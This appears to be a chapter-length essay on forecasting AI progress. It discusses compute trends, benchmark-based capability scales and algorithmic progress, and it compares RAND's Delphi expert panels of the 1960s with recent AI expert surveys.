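The longest trend line in AI forecasting is training compute. It is structured like an envelope curve, because ordinary processors gave way to graphics chips, then to chips designed for AI, and then to clusters of many thousands of them. Unlike speed, compute measures what developers put into a model, not what the model can do.

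Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law, and then about every six months as deep learning spread. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than other systems of their day.

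Even a long, steady trend can change abruptly, as the compute trend did around 2010. Over twelve years, compute grows about 150-fold if it doubles every 20 months, but nearly 17-million-fold if it doubles every six. A forecaster who extrapolated from half a century of steady data in 2010 would therefore have underestimated 2022 levels by a factor of about 100,000. Growth sped up because developers found that larger networks worked better and began to spend more on them, not because computer chips suddenly improved.

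More recent figures measure different quantities. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its rate for training runs from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. The other figures come from Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* covers all AI chips in existence, while Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* covers only those sold in each quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by You, tracks one developer's spending.

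| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 5.3 times | 5 months |
| Spending on compute by Anthropic | 4 times | 6 months |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Capacity of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

Training compute (top row) cannot keep growing so much faster than the world's stock of chips (third row) for long. If the compute used in training runs grows 5.3 times a year and the stock grows 3.3 times, the share of the stock that one run occupies grows 1.6 times a year. At that rate, if a run used one percent of all capacity at the start, runs would need all of it within ten years. Chip sales are also growing more slowly than they did in 2023. The rates cover different years, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the old doubling time for training compute was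 already a poor guide to the later 2020s.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Like devices, AI benchmarks reach their limits, usually within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined many short-lived tests into one long series. They adapted the idea from item response theory, as METR had done.

Their equation gives the score of model m on benchmark b:

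score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50 percent. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope.

The next table applies the equation to two invented tests, an easy one with difficulty 1.0 and a hard one with difficulty 2.5, both with a slope of 4. The capabilities are Ho and colleagues' published estimates.

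| Model | Capability | Score on easy test | Score on hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 92% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 96% | 5% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 99.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.9% | 65% |

In practice researchers have only the scores and must infer capabilities and difficulties from them. They can compare two tests through a model that took both. GPT-4's 92 percent on the easy test puts it 0.6 units above that test's difficulty, and its 3 percent on the hard test puts it 0.9 units below that one's, so the hard test is 1.5 units harder. GPT-5's 65 percent on the hard test puts it 0.15 units above that test's difficulty, and therefore 1.65 above that of the easy test, on which it and o3 scored almost the same. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.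 Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would fit equally well, as would stretching the whole scale, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the results against time, the best models rose along a nearly straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95 percent range 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimates also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Randomly dropping some of the benchmarks hardly changed the rate. The researchers found no clear evidence of benchmark gaming. Models looked only 0.12 units better on benchmarks that AI companies advertise than on others, a difference that chance could explain.

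Epoch publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on it in November 2025. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later, above the trend that reasoning models had followed until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The scale is weakest where one benchmark is linked to another. When a benchmark is new and almost every model fails it, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The equal spacing of the units also depends partly on the choice of equation. When Ho and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, it fitted about as well, so the data cannot show which version has the right spacing. This is a good example of what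 Lewis (2026) means in *General capability* by the lack of a true interval scale for AI.

### Composite measures in the 1970s and 1980s

Cold War forecasters also needed a single scale for machines with many characteristics. In one approach Hetman described, the analyst defines the state of the art as the highest level of accomplishment possible at a given time. For a jet engine, that level is a surface made up of the best attainable combinations of thrust, weight and fuel consumption. A designer can move along the surface by trading one characteristic against another, while technological progress moves the surface outward.

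At RAND, Alexander and Nelson quantified this for aircraft turbine engines in *Measuring Technological Change* (1973). They used regression to predict when an engine would pass its qualification test, based on characteristics such as thrust, weight and turbine temperature. An engine that passed in 1960 but had a predicted date of 1965 was five years ahead of its time. In *A Proposed Convention for Measuring the State of the Art of Products or Processes* (1981), Gordon and Munson suggested a weighted sum of characteristics, each divided by a reference value.

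Ho and colleagues improved on the RAND approach by using a scale built without dates, which can show whether progress is speeding up. On RAND's scale of predicted dates, the average engine has to advance by about one year per year, so the scale cannot show acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. However, their detection method raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

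The older measures handled trade-offs better. Ho and colleagues' equation underpredicts Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and overpredicts several Claude models' scores on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken, and it does the reverse for some Gemini models. These differences are errors on a single scale, but on a state-of-the-art surface they would be different positions at the same level of technology, just as a light engine and a powerful one can be equally advanced. The AI scale also leaves out speed and price, so it would give the same capability to two models with the same scores even if one cost a hundred times more to run. Hetman, by contrast, counted a technology as part of the state of the art only if it was economically feasible as well as technically possible.

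The engineers also had the advantage that thrust and weight mean the same thing in every decade. AI benchmarks go out of use, and the people who design new ones choose what the scale will measure next. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmarks in the 2025 fit probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers first pretrain a modern AI model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1, also write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, so they use more computation on each question. One common account of recent progress treats these methods as successive S-curves. On this account, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over as the returns to pretraining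 shrank, and the envelope kept rising.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's pretraining results, which Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI, which had released its own results two weeks earlier. Both companies reported pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text and which reinforcement learning does not affect. The figures below come from a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch's.

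| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, so losses can be compared only within one company. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o1 but still scored lower, much as the last and fastest propeller fighters lost to early jets. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch's index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. The timing is not an exact match, since o1 came out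 five months later.

Anthropic's later figures fit this succession less neatly. Its pretraining loss stood at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. A forecaster could easily have mistaken the plateau for the limit of pretraining, but it may have meant only that three models shared the same pretrained base. The stages are also used together. Jet engines replaced piston engines, but developers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and each stage can make the other more useful. A slowdown in one stage does not necessarily mean that it has reached its limit.

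The same episode was a small test of envelope forecasting. Ho and colleagues checked what the frontier trend, extended from September 2024, would have predicted for the following year, and found that the prediction was slightly too low. A new method succeeded the earlier ones, as envelope forecasting assumes, but it improved faster than they had.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modeled AI's successive waves explicitly. Some of them work at a Chinese defense research institute, which makes this one of the closer institutional parallels to Wright Field. Their formula adds up several logistic curves:

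y(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ when it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ that sets how long its growth takes. They fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023, then checked the result against counts of research papers. They concluded that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appeared.

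This is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do. A count of systems gives equal weight to minor and major models, so it could show a slowdown when a few very capable models follow many modest ones. The data also end near the curve's estimated midpoint, so the estimated ceiling of the current wave depends on the half of the curve that nobody had yet observed. The forecast also holds only if no successor arrives. The envelope forecaster assumes one will, and Jin and colleagues calculate what happens without one, but neither estimates how likely a successor is.

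### How much of the progress comes from compute

To forecast AI from compute, a forecaster needs to know how much capability a given amount of compute will buy. Ho and colleagues estimated this with a second equation, in which F_m is the training compute of model m and log is the natural logarithm:

C_m = k log F_m + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within each family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Using this value, they found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among leading models. To convert this rise into an equivalent reduction in compute, they divided it by k and took the exponential, e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. Each year, developers needed about one sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

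By this estimate, algorithms contributed about 0.30 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress, a little over half, but the uncertainty is very large. One Llama family gives a fourfold yearly saving and another gives a twentyfold saving, while the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Across the families' central estimates, the share of progress due to algorithms varies from just under half to almost three quarters.

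Kaplan's article added information from inside a laboratory. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He concluded that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Compute could also have grown several times over without crossing the stated ceiling. Anthropic may not be typical either. Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). So the disclosure supports Ho and colleagues' finding that algorithms matter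 at least as much as compute, but it does not give a better estimate of the share.

Errors in compute estimates do matter for their method. If outsiders believed that a model had used 5 × 10^26 operations when it had really used 10^26, then with k at 0.168 they would underestimate the quality of its algorithms by 0.27 units, nearly a year of algorithmic progress. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year would not change the estimated rate of progress. If the overestimate grew over time, the method would attribute to compute some gains that came from algorithms, and the true rate would be faster than six times a year.

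### Forecasting with compute as the main variable

Several well-known AI forecasts, including the biological anchors model, estimate how much compute a given ability requires and then predict when developers will have it. Better algorithms lower that requirement over time. If they cut it sixfold each year, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 2 × 10^28 with the methods of 2023, a factor of more than 200. The range around the sixfold estimate is wide enough to outweigh most uncertainty about future chips, so these forecasts are now mainly forecasts of algorithmic progress.

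A slowdown in compute would also delay AI less than such forecasts imply. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, capability would still rise by 0.30 units a year, and progress that normally takes three years would take five and a half. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier in the future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

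But algorithmic progress may slow if compute stops growing. Some improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the invented example of a method that reduces the compute needed by 10 percent at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements are like this, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a benefit of growing compute, and it would shrink if that growth stopped. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for the effect, so they assumed it was absent.

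Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and spending figures support this. Josh You puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, against $433 million for all of 2023. Some of that money paid for answering customers' questions. Much of the rest went into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, little of which appears in the figure for a single training run. Compute may therefore still be a good variable for forecasting if it includes everything a company uses for research. The size of the largest training run was a reasonable proxy for that total while the two grew together, but they no longer seem to be doing so.

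Pretraining loss is another candidate, and Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool for predicting a model's strength after pretraining. Unlike compute, it captures better algorithms but misses reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before, while measures of capability had not accelerated to match.

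Outsiders cannot easily measure algorithmic progress directly. METR had unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cold War forecasters often had no reliable measurements, whereas AI companies have many of the measurements of algorithmic progress but a commercial reason to withhold them.

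## RAND's 1963–64 expert panel and its question about intelligent machines

When forecasters have nothing to measure, they can still ask experts, and RAND had been testing ways to do this since about 1950. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The highest estimate was at first about 100 times the lowest. By the last of five questionnaires, sent out roughly a week apart, it was only about three times the lowest. Nobody could tell whether this convergence had made the estimates more accurate.

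In 1963 RAND applied the method to long-range forecasting for the first time. Gordon and Helmer asked panels of experts about the next fifty years and reported the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They argued that governments were already planning decades ahead on intuition, so someone should at least collect those intuitions systematically. One question was when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test, which very few people can do.

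### The people and the questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff, seven were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with RAND. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the computing pioneer Richard Hamming. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, between June 1963 and January 1964, and an average of 14.5 people answered each questionnaire.

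RAND kept the answers anonymous because in a committee a persuasive speaker can sway the others, and members hesitate to take back what they have said in public.

On the science panel, for example, the researchers first asked the experts to name inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years, which produced a list of 49. In the second questionnaire, each expert divided 100 percent of probability among several future periods for each invention. From this the researchers worked out the year by which that expert thought the invention had an even chance of existing. They then found the median, or middle answer, and the two quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. The interquartile range, between the two quartiles, holds the middle half.

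The researchers began giving the panel feedback in the third questionnaire. They reported the panel's view on ten inventions where the answers already agreed, and invited objections. For 17 others that the researchers thought worth pursuing, they described how far the panel agreed and asked for new dates. Experts whose dates were unusually early or late had to give a reason. In the fourth questionnaire, the researchers presented the majority's view alongside the minority's reasons and asked everyone to answer again.

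For example, most of the science panel expected doctors to be able to correct some hereditary defects chemically by 2000. A minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat the embryo and could not reach it in the womb. After the panel read this objection, its median estimate stayed at 2000 and its interquartile range narrowed from 1989–2015 to 1990–2010.

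### From "most significant intelligence on earth" to an IQ test

The automation panel's second questionnaire included a question about "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth." The upper quartile of the answers was "never," so about a quarter of the panel did not expect this to happen.

In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer replaced the question and asked instead when a machine would be available that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth, they added that a machine comprehended a test if it could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. They presented this as an example of what they had hoped to achieve by clarifying their questions but admitted that they could not show a general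 pattern of success.

The first of these shifts came mostly from the new wording, because the two questions are about different events. A machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, or even being of much use. The science panel provides a rough check, because its members also saw the original question, in almost the same words, but never the IQ version. They agreed that the event was decades away, if it ever came. The experts who received the IQ version gave a date about thirty years away.

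The move from 1995 to 1990 is harder to explain, because three things changed at once. The researchers had clarified what "comprehends" meant. They had also told the panel that most members thought the machine was at least twenty years off, but that a minority expected it sooner because they thought problems such as generalized pattern recognition would be solved by then. And the panel had changed. Ten people returned questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation figures imply that 26 people took part in all and that only four answered every time. At least four of those who answered the last questionnaire had not answered the one before, and in so small a group that alone could move the median by five years.

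To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to keep the same people and give some only the clarification and others only the feedback. They did neither, and said they could only conjecture that clearer wording had helped narrow the answers.

Outside events could also change panelists' minds between rounds. Members of the war panel who answered both the first and last questionnaires lowered their estimates of the chance of a major war within ten years, typically by a fifth. In the seven months between those questionnaires, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

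### How the spread of answers changed

On questions that four of the panels answered more than once, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least, to 73 percent of the original width, and the science panel most, to 60 percent. These figures probably overstate how readily experts converge, because the researchers dropped some questions on which the early answers were far apart.

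Experts also disagreed more about distant events. If the median date was x years ahead, the quartiles were on average at about

lower quartile = 2x/3, upper quartile = 5x/3

An event with a median of 2000 was 36 years ahead, so its quartiles would be 24 and 60 years ahead, in 1988 and 2024. The final median for the IQ machine was 26 years ahead, which gives quartiles of about 1981 and 2007, a range of 26 years. The actual range was 16 years. The automation panel therefore agreed unusually closely about this machine, although it generally converged least of the panels. In the last round alone, the range shrank from 40 years to 16, a much larger drop than the panel's average, and some of that drop may be due to the clarification.

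An interquartile range shows how much experts disagree, not how uncertain each one is. If all 19 had answered 1990 but thought they could be off by thirty years, the range would still have been zero. Gordon and Helmer collected some evidence of individual uncertainty by asking each expert for the year by which they were 90 percent confident that an event would have occurred. That year was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the 50 percent year. For an event with a median of 1990, this ratio puts the 90 percent year at about 2011.

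The weapons panel's answers show that experts may disagree about funding as well as technology. Its members gave two dates for each weapon, one assuming current policies continued and one assuming a crash program. For more than half the weapons, they thought a crash program would at least halve the wait. The last questionnaire asked simply when each weapon would be ready, so the experts also had to guess what the government would do. Their answers were about 30 percent less precise than those that assumed current policies.

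### The automation forecasts and what happened

The table compares some of the automation panel's final forecasts with what happened. A span of years means that the forecast falls between two others with known dates in Gordon and Helmer's published chronological list.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated searching of legal information | 1974–1979 | Lexis, a searchable legal database, opened in 1973 |
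| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | US clerical employment grew through the 1970s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Free translation reached the web in 1997 and became reliably grammatical about two decades later |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Models able to read such tests, diagrams included, came into wide use in the 2020s |
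| Link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants let some paralyzed people control computers but have not made anyone more intelligent |
| International agreements guaranteeing everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | No such agreement exists |

The panel did well on searching stored records, which computers of the time could nearly do. It expected good translation in the same few years as legal databases, but translation took about four decades longer. Underestimating the difficulty of language may also explain the panel's error about the IQ machine, since the machine would have to read English to take an IQ test in English. The minority who expected general pattern recognition within twenty years were wrong by a similar margin.

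In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future* (2020), a short retrospective for RAND, Bauman counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. This is fair if the only test is whether translators now exist, but the panel also gave dates, and anyone who had planned around them would have waited forty years.

The experts' population forecast was less accurate than a simple trend line. They expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. Brown reports that the panel started from birth and death rates of 36 and 19 per thousand, which imply growth of 1.7 percent a year. Holding that rate constant from 1963 would have given about 5.8 billion. The experts expected birth rates to fall sooner than they did.

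The automation panel's answers on unemployment also suggest wishful thinking. Almost everyone thought automation would cause a serious unemployment problem, and a third expected social upheaval, though one dissenter wrote that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment. The panel also rated ten remedies, such as retraining and a shorter working week, and the remedies it considered most desirable were also the ones it considered most effective and most likely. This may be because governments prefer good policies, but experts may also find it easier to believe in what they want.

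### The defects that Gordon and Helmer found

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged several weaknesses in the study. Panel membership changed, and two months between questionnaires was too long. Perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and some asked for the date of a development that could only happen gradually. One respondent complained that two people who agreed about everything might give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently. The study had no panel on international relations, and its method could not anticipate unexpected discoveries. Gordon and Helmer also considered whether published forecasts might cause or prevent the events they described.

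They also worried about the respondents' expertise, and suggested asking people to rate their own competence on each question. Each panel's questions covered so wide a field that no member could be expert in all of it, and volunteers from other panels diluted the expertise further. RAND's later experiments gave only weak support for using self-ratings. Norman Dalkey (1967), in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, reported that self-ratings had no significant correlation with individual accuracy, though they could usually be used to pick out a subgroup that did slightly better than the whole group.

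The treatment of outliers was the defect that mattered most for the IQ question. Some critics objected that using medians and quartiles penalizes the person with an unusual opinion, who may be right. The authors replied that Delphi lets people with outlying answers explain them, but conceded that they should have pressed harder for reasons and let the panel criticize those reasons. In the third round, the upper quartile for the IQ machine was 2025, so about a quarter of the answers were for that year or later. The 2025 date was close to what happened. The last questionnaire then gave the panel a reason for expecting the machine early but none for expecting it late, and the upper quartile fell to 2000, which brought the panel closer to agreement but made its forecast less accurate.

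### Whether feedback improves accuracy

One unlucky question can't show that feedback is harmful in general. RAND's researchers needed questions with answers they could check, so they used almanac-style facts. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey reports that opinions usually converged strongly over the rounds, but it was less clear whether they converged on the right answer.

In 1964 Brown and Helmer put twenty such questions to two groups of RAND staff. A group of 23 answered four questionnaires with feedback. A control group of 11 answered only twice and received no feedback at all, not even a reminder of their own earlier answers. Brown measured a group's error on each question as

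error = |log(x/T)|

where x is the group's median and T the true answer, so that guessing twice the true figure counts the same as guessing half of it. After two rounds, the group with feedback was no more accurate than the control group. The control group's answers had also drawn together, and on all but two questions by about as much. Dalkey concluded that rethinking was a major cause of the convergence, since it was all the control group had done. Feedback did have some effect. In the group that received it, the second-round interquartile range fell inside the first-round range on all twenty questions, compared with 13 in the control group.

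A second experiment, in the summer of 1967, compared questionnaires with discussion. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by anonymous questionnaire and ten in a structured meeting, where a randomly chosen leader listed the relevant facts and possible ways to work out an answer. Dalkey had expected the meetings to do better because people can exchange more information face to face. The questionnaires were slightly more accurate, but only one measure showed a statistically significant difference. The median of the students' private guesses before a meeting was more accurate than the answer they agreed on.

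But the questionnaire groups were less accurate in the fourth round than in the second, despite more feedback. The students may have been tired, since they answered a whole set of questions in one afternoon, or they may have exchanged everything useful by the second round, after which their answers drifted.

Dalkey pointed out that, even without feedback, the median is always at least as close to the true answer as half the individual answers are. If the true answer is higher than the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is. If the true answer is lower, the same applies to everyone who answered above the median. Some of Delphi's success may come from this arithmetic, which requires only a single round of private guesses.

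The best early evidence for Delphi as a forecasting method came from Robert Campbell's doctoral research at the University of California, Los Angeles. Brown describes how Campbell split two graduate seminars in business forecasting, with half of each using Delphi and the other half conferring freely. They forecast 16 economic statistics for the first quarter of 1966, and the Delphi groups were more accurate. This supports Delphi over ordinary discussion but doesn't show that feedback was the reason, because the Delphi groups also worked anonymously and sent in four separate sets of answers. Forecasts a few months ahead and questions about existing facts also reveal little about a panel's accuracy over 26 years. Students forecasting economic statistics can work from recent figures, but nobody in 1964 had relevant data on machines that could take an IQ test.

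### Sackman's critique and the defense of Delphi

By the early 1970s, companies and governments in several countries had published hundreds of Delphi studies. RAND then issued a severe, Air Force-funded attack on the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and related publications and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for psychological tests.

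Most Delphi studies did not meet these standards. They rarely explained how they had chosen their experts or what qualified them, and they graphed interquartile ranges without testing whether forecasts differed significantly from one another. Sackman cited the 1964 study as an example because it presented medians, quartiles and some scatterplots but did not try to check the forecasts against events. He concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that governments and companies should drop it until experiments had established its principles.

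Sackman's strongest objection was that only the first round gives independent judgments, and that later rounds produce group suggestion rather than real consensus. Nineteen people who answer separately provide nineteen pieces of evidence, even if some share the same sources. After they see the group's median, their answers partly repeat one another. The history of the IQ question and RAND's own experiment with a control group fit his objection. A narrower range in the last round is therefore not, by itself, a reason to trust the median more.

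Other parts of the critique are weaker. To show that experts add little, Sackman cited a study of forecasts of US national output in which the experts' average error was $10 billion and that of a simple extrapolation was $12 billion. He called these effectively the same, but the experts' error was a sixth smaller. He also judged Delphi against a standard that no long-range forecast could meet. Psychologists can check a test against how people perform a year later, but nobody in 1964 could check a forecast for 1990. Sackman wanted specialists in psychological testing to take over, which would have improved the wording and the choice of respondents but would not have allowed anyone to check the forecasts sooner.

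Some of Delphi's defenders said the method was a tool, and that nobody needs to validate a tool each time they use it. Sackman replied that this may be true of a ruler, but a questionnaire is reliable only under the conditions in which someone has tested it. Ten years earlier, Gordon and Helmer had made the better argument that planners have to rely on somebody's judgment, and that vague questions, doubtful expertise and bias are at least as common in committees. Sackman did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so his evidence can't show that planners would do better with one of those.

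*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, acknowledged "a slight disenchantment" with such studies but defended their purpose. It proposed judging a forecast by whether it helps planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. The IQ question removed an avoidable uncertainty by defining "comprehends." But experts in 1964 also had genuine reasons to be unsure when such a machine would arrive, and the final range was too narrow to reflect that.

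Delphi remained in use despite the criticism. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant, et al., 2023) reports that many disciplines now use the method, most notably medicine. Medical researchers often want specialists to agree on a shared recommendation, and for that purpose convergence is itself a result.

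## Surveys and panels of AI experts since 2016

AI forecasters still consult experts, and some still use Delphi. Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The largest exercises use only some parts of Delphi.

### Four designs

AI Impacts runs the biggest surveys. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The October 2023 edition covered researchers from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Each person answered once, alone, and saw only part of the questionnaire.

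Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they combined the 2023 answers. For each milestone, a respondent gave three points, such as the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will arrive by year t, and so on for all N respondents. P(t) is the average of these probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%. The averaged curve reflects how sure each expert was, which Gordon and Helmer discarded in 1964 by taking one date from each expert and reporting the median.

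The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in threats to humanity and "superforecasters," people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. The 169 participants, about half from each group, went through four stages of forecasting and debate. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award accuracy prizes, so on distant questions they also scored how well participants predicted one another's answers.

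The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has sent out five or six questions a month since June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

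*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used Delphi to ask experts which questions researchers on AI forecasting should study and by what methods, rather than to make predictions. Of 32 people invited, 15 took part. Four facilitators merged the participants' suggestions into a list and sent it back for comment, and 12 of the 15 then scored each item for importance and feasibility. The highest priorities included how to check forecasts that have only partly come due and how good the available measures of AI performance are. Nobody scored an item twice, so the study can't show whether opinions converged.

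| Delphi feature | AI Impacts survey | Persuasion tournament | LEAP | 2020 Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes; published data carry no names | Unclear; participants debated in teams | Separate answers, reported as group results | Unclear; facilitators relayed the answers |
| Repeated rounds | No; each edition draws a new sample | Yes, four stages | Monthly surveys, with some questions repeated later | Two rounds with different tasks |
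| Feedback of group answers | No | Yes | Yes, through published results | Suggestions, but not scores |
| Exchange of reasons | No | Yes, with rewards for persuasive ones | Panelists write reasons; organizers publish analyses | Comments on the merged list |
| Selection and weighting | Authors at top venues, unweighted | Specialists and superforecasters, reported separately | Four expert fields, weighted to match the people first invited | Mostly people with experience in economics or forecasting |

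### What the experts expected

Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is narrower. It requires a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a date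 of 2047.

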